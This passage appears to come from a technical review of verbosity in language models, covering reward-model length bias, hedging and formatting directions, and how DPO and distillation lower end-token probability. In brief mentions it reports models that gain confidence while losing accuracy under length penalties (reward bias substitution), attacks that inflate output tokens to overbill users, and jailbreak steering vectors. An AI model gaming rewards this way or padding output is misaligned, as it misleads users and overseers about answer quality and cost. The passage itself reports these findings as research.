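Much of this dispute goes away if the target is that length should not affect the scores of equally good answers. In the example, the score $q$ meets this target even though its correlation with length is 0.5, while $0.8q - 0.4\ell$ fails it even though its correlation with length is zero. Hu and colleagues could also accept this target, as long as quality includes useful information. The remaining disagreement is about which information is useful, which can't be settled by geometry.

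### What a fixed dataset can't reveal

A correction can also shorten answers but make something else worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a per-token penalty. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's expressed confidence rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

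They call this reward bias substitution. When longer answers no longer get higher rewards, training more strongly reinforces other traits that the reward model scores highly, such as sounding confident, and cutting hedges also saves tokens. That explanation is plausible, but the model might also have answered worse because it had fewer tokens to work out the answer.

They also prove a more general result by constructing four starting models for which every measurement on a fixed dataset is identical, even if the evaluators know the true quality of each answer. After training with the same corrected reward, the correction is a clean success for one model, a success with side effects for another, a substitution for a third and an overcorrection for the last. The outcomes differ because training changes which answers the model writes, and the reward may behave differently on the new answers.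 They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to rule out the bad outcomes.

### Tests for a length direction

These failures suggest what a claimed length direction should have to show:

1. Among answers with the same content, the projection onto it rises with length. Among answers of the same length, it stays flat as quality changes. The direction $2u + v$ would pass the first half of this test and fail the second.
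2. Repeating an answer and adding new information to it should both raise the projection. If only new information does, the direction represents information.
3. It separates long from short answers when all of them are complete and have the same formatting, and it does so on answers that played no part in finding it.
4. Directions built from different kinds of text agree, or at least work on each other's answers.
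5. Changing the activations along it changes the reward or the answer's length by more than random directions do. A calculation of how much each part of the network contributes to the score is no substitute, because *reward-lens* (2026) reports that such linear attributions failed to predict the effects of activation patching in two reward models.
6. Removing it leaves judgements between answers of equal length unchanged.
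7. When a reward model without it selects answers or trains a language model, the answers get less verbose without becoming less accurate, more confident or more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking this with at least two starting models from different families.

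## Is verbosity one feature or several?

Verbosity is probably several features. Researchers have found directions for hedging and for formatting and have steered models along both. One reward model scores longer answers higher and hedged answers lower, which a single verbosity direction can't explain. There is much less evidence on elaboration, caveats and restatement, and hardly anyone has tested how the parts of verbosity relate inside a model.

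### Two answers of the same length

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. One answer, under the heading "Hard-boiled eggs", reads, "I'm not completely sure, but I think ten minutes of boiling is enough. Large eggs may need longer. Heat makes the proteins in the yolk bond and set. So, to sum up, boil it for ten minutes."

Another goes: "Ten minutes of boiling is enough. Heat makes the proteins in the yolk bond and set. The white sets first because heat reaches it sooner. Putting the egg in cold water afterwards stops the cooking and helps loosen the shell."

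If each word counts as one token, and so does the mark that creates the heading, both answers have 40 tokens:

| Part | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 6 |
| Hedge (doubt about the answer) | 7 | 0 |
| Caveat (a case where the answer doesn't hold) | 5 | 0 |
| Elaboration (new information) | 10 | 34 |
| Restatement | 9 | 0 |
| Formatting | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

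If two answers are equally long for different reasons, a perfect length probe would give the same reading for both, and a per-token penalty would penalize them equally. Preference tuning could also shift a model from one kind of answer to the other without changing its average length.

### Hedging

Ideally, a reward model would give its lowest score to a wrong answer stated confidently. Fein and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They gave five reward models the same answer in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred the direct version of a wrong answer, although AllenAI's model preferred the hedged version on one benchmark. When the team hedged the right answer and left the wrong ones direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points.

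They then built a hedging direction from the difference in means between the two forms and removed it. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks, before and after:

| Reward model | Prefers the hedged form of a wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |
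| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |

The hedge lowered the four newer models' accuracy by 23 to 31 points, whereas roughly 300 extra words in a maths solution had lowered it by 8 to 25. The hedge adds only seven words, so its length can hardly explain the penalty.

The most informative case is DeBERTa, which strongly favoured verbose maths solutions but scored answers lower for hedging. A single direction that rose with both elaboration and hedging would move the score the same way for both, so at least two directions must affect the score.

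The newer models penalised both wordiness in maths and hedging, but results from AllenAI's model suggest that its scores don't depend on a single direction for both. If the length and hedging directions lay along one line, removing either would change every score identically, even if they pointed opposite ways. On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered the average score of good answers from 0.41 to 0.34, while removing the hedging direction raised it to 1.43.

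One direction captures nearly all of the contrast between hedged and direct answers. A linear classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00, which fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 after the team removed that direction. When the team did the same for length, the AUC stayed as high as 0.77 in one model. But every hedged answer began with the same phrase, so the direction might represent little more than that phrase. To check, the team looked at 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which answer a model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones. The direction therefore seems to respond to other wordings too, at least a little.

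The penalty for hedging had also obscured a difference between questions that Skywork's Qwen3-8B model could answer and questions it got wrong. The model originally preferred the direct form of the right answer 97% of the time on questions it could answer and 92% of the time on those it got wrong. Without the hedging direction, these figures were 68% and 48%, a much larger gap.

Models that write text also have a hedging direction. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions. A larger model rated how much doubt each answer expressed. The team then computed the direction for each dataset by taking the mean activation at the last token of questions with doubtful answers and subtracting the mean for questions with confident ones. From the middle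 layers onward, the directions from the three datasets were very similar. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful and subtracting it made them more confident, and the direction from one dataset had the same effects on the other two.

A model's expressed doubt can differ from its actual uncertainty, which Ji and colleagues estimated by sampling several answers to a question and measuring how much their meanings varied. In Llama, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.34 across the datasets. They then used the direction to bring expressed doubt closer to actual uncertainty. Llama's rate of confident wrong answers fell from 32% to 22%, and its rate of refusing to answer rose from 19% to 28%. "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt in few words, so steering towards doubt could either shorten or lengthen an answer.

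### Formatting

Stolfo and colleagues built format vectors the same way as their conciseness vector. To see what a vector represents, they fed it directly into the model's final step and checked which tokens it made more likely. In Phi-3, the bullet-list vector made bullets and asterisks more likely, and the highlighted-text vector did the same for the asterisks that mark bold and italics. Across four models, steering with format vectors raised the average share of answers in the intended format from about 10% to 30%, without any written instruction. Those averages also cover formats unrelated to verbosity, such as lowercase text.

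They also steered Phi-3 with a format vector and a length vector at once, adding each at the layer where it had worked best alone. Answers followed both instructions more often. They kept the vectors at separate layers because earlier attempts to merge several vectors into one had mostly failed. The result shows that both vectors can take effect together, but not whether the format vector changes length when used alone. It might well do so if a model writes more once it has started a list.

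Some formats are easier to steer than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), bullet points and step-by-step structure were among the ten most steerable traits in both a Llama and a Qwen model. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten least steerable. The most steerable traits tended to be ones that chatbots already show often.

Formatting habits are distinctive enough to identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell which model had written a text. One test replaced everything except the markdown (headings, lists, bold, italics and code blocks) with a placeholder. The classifier still identified which of four tuned models had written an answer 77.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the corresponding base models, accuracy was only 38.5%, so most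 of these habits seem to come from post-training. However, the tuned models answered chat prompts while the base models continued web pages, which may account for part of the difference.

The same work shows that models' styles remain distinguishable when their answers are similar in length. When the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, a classifier that saw the full text still identified which model wrote it with 93.0% accuracy, down from 96.3% without that instruction.

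A model's formatting can also change between releases. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations in 5.2% and 11.1%. The stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style. The comparison covered only outputs, so it can't show whether a formatting direction inside the model changed.

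### Elaboration, caveats and restatement

For the other parts of verbosity, most of the evidence is about what reward models and people prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separately measured preferences for length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one trait, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, which helps keep the effects of rewriting out of the comparison. The team tested four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per trait.

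The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time but the longer version only 60.1% of the time. In one example, the list version has 12 words plus its numbering and the plain version has 11, so a preference for length can hardly explain the preference for lists. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for vagueness and for jargon.

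The length pairs are less clean. One 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise became a 41-word sentence that adds examples (elaboration), says that people "may" benefit (a hedge), and replaces stronger muscles with "muscular fortification" (jargon). A direction built from such pairs would mix the three, even if the model represented each one separately.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples that mark the exaggerated version as the worse answer. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models' preference had already matched people's and training pushed it too low. The preferences therefore differ in how far they are from people's and in how easily training changes them. Training a model against length alone and then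 measuring its preference for vagueness would show whether the two preferences are linked inside the model.

People also distinguish elaboration from padding. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted the reasons behind votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and found both thoroughness and conciseness among the most common. A reader can reasonably want all the relevant information in as few words as possible, but these two preferences would contradict each other if verbosity were one scale. GPT-4's judgments reflected a similar distinction in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

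There is one small clue about how models represent restatement internally. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B. On a truthfulness benchmark, the ten features most closely tied to preference included one labeled "concluding or summarizing statements". The label was generated automatically, and nobody has shown that changing the feature makes a model repeat itself more or less. There is even less evidence about caveats. Caveats and hedges often use the same words, such as "may", but a caveat can be entirely confident, so a direction that represents expressed doubt doesn't necessarily represent caveats too.

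### Tuning can move the parts separately

A reward model that scores the parts differently can change what an answer contains without changing its length. Suppose it adds 0.05 points for each token of elaboration, subtracts 0.1 for each token of hedging, and gives all other tokens zero. The first answer about the egg then scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the second scores 1.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the second has an 87% chance of being preferred, although both have 40 tokens.

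Suppose a reward favors elaboration and penalizes hedging. If a model's answers usually contain more elaboration than hedging, the reward will correlate positively with length, and training on it should produce longer, more confident answers. If a researcher then measured verbosity along a single direction, the increase in elaboration and the decrease in hedging might partly cancel in the projection.

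Preferences for the parts also vary between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly human annotators favour various traits, with positive numbers for traits they encourage and negative numbers for traits they discourage:

| Trait | MultiPref | Chatbot arena data | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More bold and italics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

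Annotators favoured verbosity in all three datasets, but those in PRISM hardly cared about bold and italics. Tuning on PRISM would therefore encourage longer answers but do little to encourage bold text, while tuning on MultiPref would encourage both.

A dataset can teach a preference only if its pairs differ in the relevant trait. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use sparse autoencoders to find which preferences a dataset can measure, without choosing the traits beforehand. If hardly any pairs differ in hedging, for example, any change in hedging from tuning must come from something else.

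Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tracked features during preference training. They froze two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback to train a small adapter that raises or lowers sparse autoencoder features at one layer. The adapter increased the share of active features related to style, such as markdown, lists and punctuation, by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger. It reduced the share related to ethics, safety and honesty by 44% and 54%.

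The adapter lowered the loss mainly by changing the style features. Switching off those changes raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12 in the smaller model and from 2.46 to 3.21 in the larger. Switching off its changes to the ethics, safety and honesty features raised the loss only to 2.63 and 2.67 respectively.

But answers became 30% shorter in the smaller model and 16% longer in the larger one. Style features therefore went up whether length rose or fell, as one would expect if formatting and length were separate. This evidence is fairly weak because the adapter badly damaged the text. The larger model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and the lengths of incoherent answers may not mean much. SimPO also divides the reward by length, so it encourages long answers less than DPO does.

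### How to tell one direction from a bundle

The simplest test is to compute the cosine similarity between the directions for hedging, formatting and elaboration. If these were one feature, their directions should be nearly parallel, with cosines close to 1 or −1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so even 0.2 would suggest that two of them are related.

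Researchers have run this test on a conciseness vector, but not to compare it with other parts of verbosity. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) compares it with vectors for the language of the answer and for jailbreaks, which make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. All the cosines were close to zero at every depth, but there was little reason to expect brevity to resemble either of the others.

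A low cosine between two verbosity vectors wouldn't settle whether verbosity is one feature or several, because very different vectors for the same trait can work equally well, as Braun and colleagues found. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), two methods for imitating an author's style did about equally well, although the average cosine between their vectors was between −0.03 and −0.05 at each layer.

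The cosine also depends on how researchers extract the directions. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) reports cosines of 0.41, 0.49 and 0.53 between an empathetic and a formal style in the same model, using three extraction methods. If answers with lists in the data usually contain more elaboration too, the directions for lists and elaboration will look more alike than they are.

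A fairer test would use pairs of texts that differ in only one part of verbosity, such as hedging or formatting, and would build two directions for each part from separate sets of prompts. If the two hedging directions had a cosine of 0.9 with each other but only 0.1 with the formatting directions, that would be good evidence that hedging and formatting are separate features.

A related measure, which Braun applied to behaviours other than verbosity, is the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference over all pairs. If verbosity consisted of five perpendicular parts of equal weight, and each long answer differed from its short partner in just one of them, each difference would have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with the average. With a single feature and no noise, the cosine would be 1. Noise would also lower the cosine, so a low value alone wouldn't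 prove that verbosity is several features.

It would be more convincing to steer along one part's direction and measure the change in every part. Let $M_{ij}$ be the change in part $j$ after a fixed push along the direction for part $i$. Suppose a push for hedging adds 10 words of hedging and 5 of elaboration, and a push for elaboration adds 20 words of hedging and 10 of elaboration. The rows of $M$ are then proportional, as they should be if both pushes act on a single feature. If each push instead adds 10 words of its own part and none of the other, the parts are separate.

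Stolfo and colleagues steered format and length together, so their results don't fill in this table. Intermediate results would also be hard to interpret, because the parts of verbosity can affect each other through the text. For example, a model that has just written a heading may elaborate only because a heading is normally followed by a section.

It would also help to know whether a general length vector $v$ is a weighted sum of the directions $p_i$ for the parts:

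$$v = \sum_i a_i\, p_i + e, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert e \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The weights $a_i$ minimize the remainder $e$. Five random directions in 4,096 dimensions would explain about 0.1% of $v$ on average, so an $R^2$ of even 10% would be far above chance. If the parts were perpendicular and three of them had cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with $v$, those three would explain 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.77, or 77%, of $v$.

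The other 23% could be noise or a representation of length itself. Steering with $e$ alone would help distinguish the two possibilities. If answers still got longer, with the same mix of hedges, lists and elaboration as before, the model would seem to have a length feature in addition to the parts. Nobody appears to have published, for any model, this decomposition or a full table of how steering each part affects the others.

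## Do tuned models write more because they are less inclined to stop?

Tuned models probably write more in part because they are less likely to stop. In two experiments, DPO made a model less likely to stop at points where an existing answer ends, and the model's own answers grew longer. But a lower stopping probability can mean either that the model keeps writing after its answer is complete or that its answers now cover more. No published experiment seems to have separated these explanations for an ordinary preference-tuned chat model.

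### The arithmetic of stopping

Let $s_t$ be the stopping probability at step $t$, given the text so far. An answer ends at step $t$ only if the model went on at every earlier step and then stopped:

$$P(T = t) = s_t \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} (1 - s_k)$$

Suppose a model writes 20-token sentences and can stop only at the end of one. If the probability $s$ of stopping there is always 0.2, its answers average 5 sentences, or 100 tokens. If $s$ is 0.1, they average 10 sentences, or 200 tokens. Doubling the length takes only a small change in the model's token scores. The log-odds of stopping, $\log\big(s/(1-s)\big)$, fall from −1.39 to −2.20, so lowering the end token's score by 0.81 at each sentence end is enough.

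The average stopping probability over a whole answer is a misleading measure of a model's inclination to stop. If the software samples from the model's own probabilities and every answer ends, the stopping probabilities along an answer add up to 1 on average, however long the answers are. In the example, the totals are 5 × 0.2 = 1 and 10 × 0.1 = 1. Longer answers spread the same total over more tokens, so their average is lower.

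*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) studies attacks that a provider could use to make a model write more tokens and charge for them. The attacks sharply lowered the mean stopping probability, which the paper interprets as delayed termination. But the mean would also fall if the model had longer answers to write and still stopped with near certainty at the end of each. A better test compares stopping probabilities at the same point in the same text.

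### What a preference loss does to the end token

DPO treats the end token like any other token, so it makes stopping more likely where the preferred answer ends and less likely where the rejected answer ends. When the rejected answer is shorter, DPO lowers the chance of stopping at that earlier point. This argument is derived from the DPO loss rather than from measurements.

The points where an answer goes on also matter, because making the next word more likely leaves less probability for the end token. To see the total effect, suppose that a single score $z$ sets the stopping probability $s$ at every sentence end. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of stopping at a rate of $1 - s$ and lowers the log-probability of going on at a rate of $s$. An answer of $n$ sentences goes on $n - 1$ times and stops once, so its log-probability changes at the rate

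$$(1 - s) - (n - 1)\,s = 1 - ns$$

For a preferred answer of $n_w$ sentences and a rejected one of $n_l$, the DPO step then moves $z$ in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[(1 - n_w s) - (1 - n_l s)\big] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\; s\,(n_w - n_l)$$

With $s$ = 0.2, a 10-sentence winner and a 5-sentence loser, the bracket is −1. If the 5-sentence answer wins instead, it is +1. If both answers have the same length, the pushes cancel and the bracket is 0.

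A mild imbalance in the data can still have a large effect if training continues until the loss stops falling. Suppose that the two answers in every pair differ by 5 sentences and the longer one wins 55% of the time. If the model can change only its stopping probability, from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$\Delta = \beta\,(n_w - n_l)\,\log\frac{1 - s'}{1 - s}$$

The loss is lowest when the longer answer's predicted chance of winning is as close as possible to 55%. Starting from $s$ = 0.2 and an average of 100 tokens, this gives:

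| $\beta$ | Stopping probability after training | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 120 tokens |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 150 tokens |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 900 tokens |
| 0.1 | 0 | never stops |

At $\beta$ = 0.1, even a model that never stopped would give the longer answer only a 53% chance, so the loss keeps pushing the stopping probability down.

The toy model exaggerates the effect, because training can also lower a real model's loss by changing what it writes, and developers end training early. But Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments, where answers grew far more than you would expect from the slight imbalance in the data, especially at smaller $\beta$.

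A real network also computes the end token's score from the text. It could learn to stop less often in general, or only to stop less often after thin answers. We can't determine which from the derivation, because that depends on how the network generalises from the training pairs.

Training examples that lack an end token should make the problem worse. If developers cut off long answers at a maximum length, the 10-sentence winner loses its end token, the only part of the answer that made stopping more likely. The winner's contribution to the step then falls from −1 to −1.8. There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how much this lengthens answers after preference tuning.

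*REFA* (2024) adds a term to the preference loss that can directly raise or lower the probability of the end token. It focuses on the risk that a model trained mostly on short answers will stop too early, rather than too late. Training the same model with and without such a term would show how much of the change in length comes from stopping alone.

### Stopping probability before and after DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, made one of the few direct measurements. They applied DPO to an SFT version of Mistral-7B using UltraFeedback, then compared each token's log-probability under the tuned and reference models on held-out answers. DPO lowered the probability of most tokens. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end token's probability fell the most, and it fell further at smaller values of $\beta$.

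At the best value of $\beta$, the model's own answers grew from 205 to 359 tokens. In the toy model with 20-token sentences, lowering the end token's score by only about 0.6 would produce this growth.

They also compared DPO with two variants that define the reward differently:

| Training | Average length | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 205 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 359 | 16.3 |
| Reward based on how well the answer predicts the prompt | 389 | 13.6 |
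| Reward based on the answer's probability, with no reference model | 745 | 12.8 |

The variant without a reference model gave the end token the most extreme probabilities and wrote by far the longest answers. With DPO, the end token's probability differed more clearly between the ends of preferred answers and the ends of rejected ones. This fits the derivation, in which DPO raises that probability at the end of preferred answers and lowers it at the end of rejected ones. Liu, Liu and Cohan credit the reference model with keeping the end token's probability more stable.

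The second measurement comes from *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Chinese dialogues between therapists and autistic children. After SFT, *TD-DPO* used 912 preference pairs to teach the model not to go along with a child's mistakes. The preferred replies averaged about 16 characters and the rejected ones about 13.

Researchers gave each model an expert-checked correct reply and measured the probability of the end token at the point where the reply ends. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT. They then let the models continue for another 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The DPO model's typical stopping probability stayed lower throughout, and more of its continuations never reached 0.3.

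In ordinary use, the DPO model's replies averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 9.5 after SFT. The share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%, which suggests that the model sometimes kept writing after it had completed its answer. Replies this short may be weak evidence about answers of several hundred tokens.

Their remedy, TD-DPO, changes the weights of tokens in the rejected reply. Tokens that also appear in the preferred reply count half, and tokens that differ count double. They also tried applying the weights to the preferred reply or to both:

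| Where the weights apply | Average length | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (DPO) | 17.8 tokens | 4.1% |
| Preferred reply only | 17.2 tokens | 5.3% |
| Both replies | 11.0 tokens | 1.4% |
| Rejected reply only (TD-DPO) | 7.8 tokens | 0.3% |

These results partly support the derivation, if the end token counts as shared. Halving the downward push on the end token gave the shortest replies, and that model's stopping probability stayed close to the SFT model's. But under the derivation, halving only the upward push should have made replies longer than DPO did, and they were not longer. The doubled weights on other tokens may also have affected length.

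### When two models use different end tokens

The most detailed study of a collapse in stopping probability concerns distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, used on-policy distillation, where the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each of its tokens. If $\pi_E$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student, the training signal for the token $y_t$ is

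$$A_t = \log \pi_E(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. A negative signal makes the token less likely.

The student was the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was the post-trained Qwen3-4B. The student normally ends its answers with a token that marks the end of a document. The teacher is more likely to use one that marks the end of a chat turn. The student gave that token a probability of about $10^{-11}$.

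Suppose the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and a different end token 0.9. The teacher is more likely to stop than the student. But the signal for the student's end token is $\log(0.001/0.8) = -6.7$, which strongly discourages stopping. The student almost never samples the other end token, so it doesn't learn to use it instead.

During training, the probability of the student's own end token fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and many answers ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens. The answers often reached the correct result early and then repeated themselves. The size of the fall is a little hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues measured the probability at the last position of each answer, including answers that the limit had cut off. Those answers could end mid-sentence, where a low stopping probability is normal.

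The attempted fixes are better evidence about the cause. Setting the software to stop at either end token made almost no difference, because the student still rarely produced the second one and training still suppressed the first. Adding up the probabilities of all end tokens and treating them as one action largely solved the problem. In the example, the teacher's total is 0.901, so the signal becomes $\log(0.901/0.8) = +0.12$. Two other fixes that changed the training signal worked about as well.

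The same correction shortened answers in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although Llama's were still much longer than the teacher's. The Gemma student and teacher had the same end tokens in their settings but tended to use different ones, so checking the settings wouldn't have revealed the mismatch.

This explanation is incomplete. Yang and colleagues also used K2-Horizon-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. A student that started from the pretrained checkpoint learned to use the teacher's end token, but later in training its stopping probability collapsed and almost every answer reached the length limit. This happened even with the correction, though more gradually, and the cause is unknown.

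For a smaller increase in length early in training, they suggest another cause. The signal $A_t$ scores one token at a time and ignores how much the student and teacher will disagree later if the answer goes on. Counting those later disagreements would add an upward push of

$$s\,C \ge 0$$

to the end token's score, where $C$ is the disagreement expected after the current step. Leaving it out favours going on, most of all early in training when the two models still differ a lot.

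None of this involves preference tuning, which usually starts from an SFT model that already uses the right end token. But anyone who compares stopping probabilities before and after tuning should add up the probabilities of all the end tokens, because a switch from one to another could otherwise look like a drop in the probability of stopping.

### Failing to stop or planning more

A tuned model might write more because it keeps going after it has said everything it needed to, which makes the extra length padding. Or it might aim for a fuller answer from the start and stop once that answer is complete, in which case the extra length could be useful.

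Comparing stopping probabilities at identical prefixes can separate these, but only if the text is complete by any reasonable standard:

| Text that both models read | If the tuned model fails to stop | If the tuned model plans more |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer that could say more | Tuned model less likely to stop | Tuned model less likely to stop |
| Full answer with nothing to add | Tuned model less likely to stop | Both about equally likely to stop |

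The results from Liu, Liu and Cohan are ambiguous because their held-out answers include rejected ones, which may well be incomplete. The results from Lai and colleagues support the explanation that tuned models fail to stop, because an expert had checked the replies. Stopping probability also shouldn't be measured at the ends of the tuned model's own answers, since it will tend to be high where the model happened to stop.

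This test can miss a problem even when the end points are good, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found with pruned reasoning models in *To Reason but Not to Stop*. Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer resources to run. The researchers replayed correct chains of reasoning from the original models through the pruned ones. At the point where the original model had stopped reasoning, they measured the probability of the token that ends the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights pruned still gave that token an average probability of 0.92 on MATH-500 problems.

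Yet the same model often failed to stop when it wrote its own reasoning. On problems that the original model had solved, 16.8% of its attempts never finished, up from 3.8% with half the weights removed. Of the unfinished attempts, 41% already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The stopping signal still worked at a good place to stop, but the model got stuck repeating itself before reaching one. Pruning 70% of the weights damaged the stopping signal as well, and the probability fell to 0.04.

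A preference-tuned model could behave similarly. It might have a normal probability of stopping after a properly finished answer, but rarely write text that reaches such an ending. To detect this, researchers would also have to measure the probability of stopping throughout the model's own answers.

### Changing only the end token

A second test leaves the tuned model alone except for adding a constant $c$ to the end token's score at every step. The stopping probability becomes

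$$s' = \frac{s\,e^c}{1 - s + s\,e^c}$$

A tuned model might average 200 tokens because it stops with probability 0.1 at each sentence end. Setting $c$ = 0.81 doubles that probability to 0.2 and brings the average back to 100 tokens. Another model might also write 200 tokens but plan them, with a stopping probability of 0.0001 at each sentence end until it has finished and 0.99 after that. The same constant changes these probabilities to about 0.0002 and 0.996, so its answers barely get shorter. If a small constant undoes most of the growth from tuning, the tuned model is probably less inclined to stop. If only a very large constant does this, and the answers then break off before they are complete, the model is probably planning more.

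Nobody seems to have run this test on a preference-tuned model and the SFT model it came from. The closest experiment, in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), started from a base model instead. It left the model's weights alone and changed its output probabilities with three handwritten rules. One rule slowly raised the probability of the end token as the answer went on. The others penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words and symbols, such as "I" and "should".

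With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, up from 2.4% without them. A simple change to the output can therefore produce much of what looks like learned behaviour, possibly including when to stop. Hewitt and colleagues combined the three rules in this result, so it doesn't show what the end-token rule contributed by itself.

Some methods shorten reasoning by inserting the token that normally ends it, but this doesn't always make the model stop reasoning. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) found that models often kept reasoning in the part meant for the final answer, corrected themselves, and then produced the token again. Increasing the model's attention to the inserted token made this less common. A token that ends the whole response allows no further text, so if it were forced too early, the only sign would be an incomplete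 answer.

### What the extra tokens say

A model that uses the extra tokens to repeat its answer has probably failed to stop, while one that adds relevant information probably planned to say more. The long answers from the distilled and pruned models were often repetitive, so those are fairly clear failures to stop.

The evidence from reasoning models is less clear. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) had models answer after each step of their reasoning, to find the last point at which the answer changed. About half of the reasoning tokens came after that point. That is the most a model could save by stopping at the ideal moment. It doesn't show that the later reasoning was unnecessary, because a check that confirms the answer also leaves it unchanged, and the result of a check isn't available until the model has done it.

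The evidence for preference-tuned chat models is mixed. Singhal and colleagues suspected that their models' answers got longer by becoming more descriptive, which would mean the models planned to say more. An offer of further help after a complete answer is closer to a failure to stop, although a model may have learned it as a normal part of an answer. Reading the text can't settle such cases, so it's best combined with the other two tests.

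### Directions and attention heads that affect stopping

Nguyen and colleagues found a direction that helps their pruned models finish. They took chains of reasoning that already contained enough to identify the correct answer and let a pruned model continue each one several times. The direction is the difference in means between continuations that ended and continuations that ran to the token limit. Because both groups continue the same text, the problem's topic and difficulty should cancel out.

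The directions from versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 to 70% of the weights removed had cosine similarities of at least 0.87. Adding such a direction during generation made answers shorter and more accurate across six reasoning models. But the direction separates finishing an answer from getting stuck in repetition, so it might have little effect on a chat model that writes long answers without repeating itself.

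Some evidence also suggests that learning to stop makes networks track length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) trained otherwise identical networks with and without an end token on three tasks. Only the networks with an end token organised their activations by the length of the text so far. They also did worse than the others on outputs longer than those in training, even when the researchers made every network continue to the correct length. These networks predate today's chatbots, but the comparison suggests that some of the length information probes find could come from training on end tokens, before any preference tuning.

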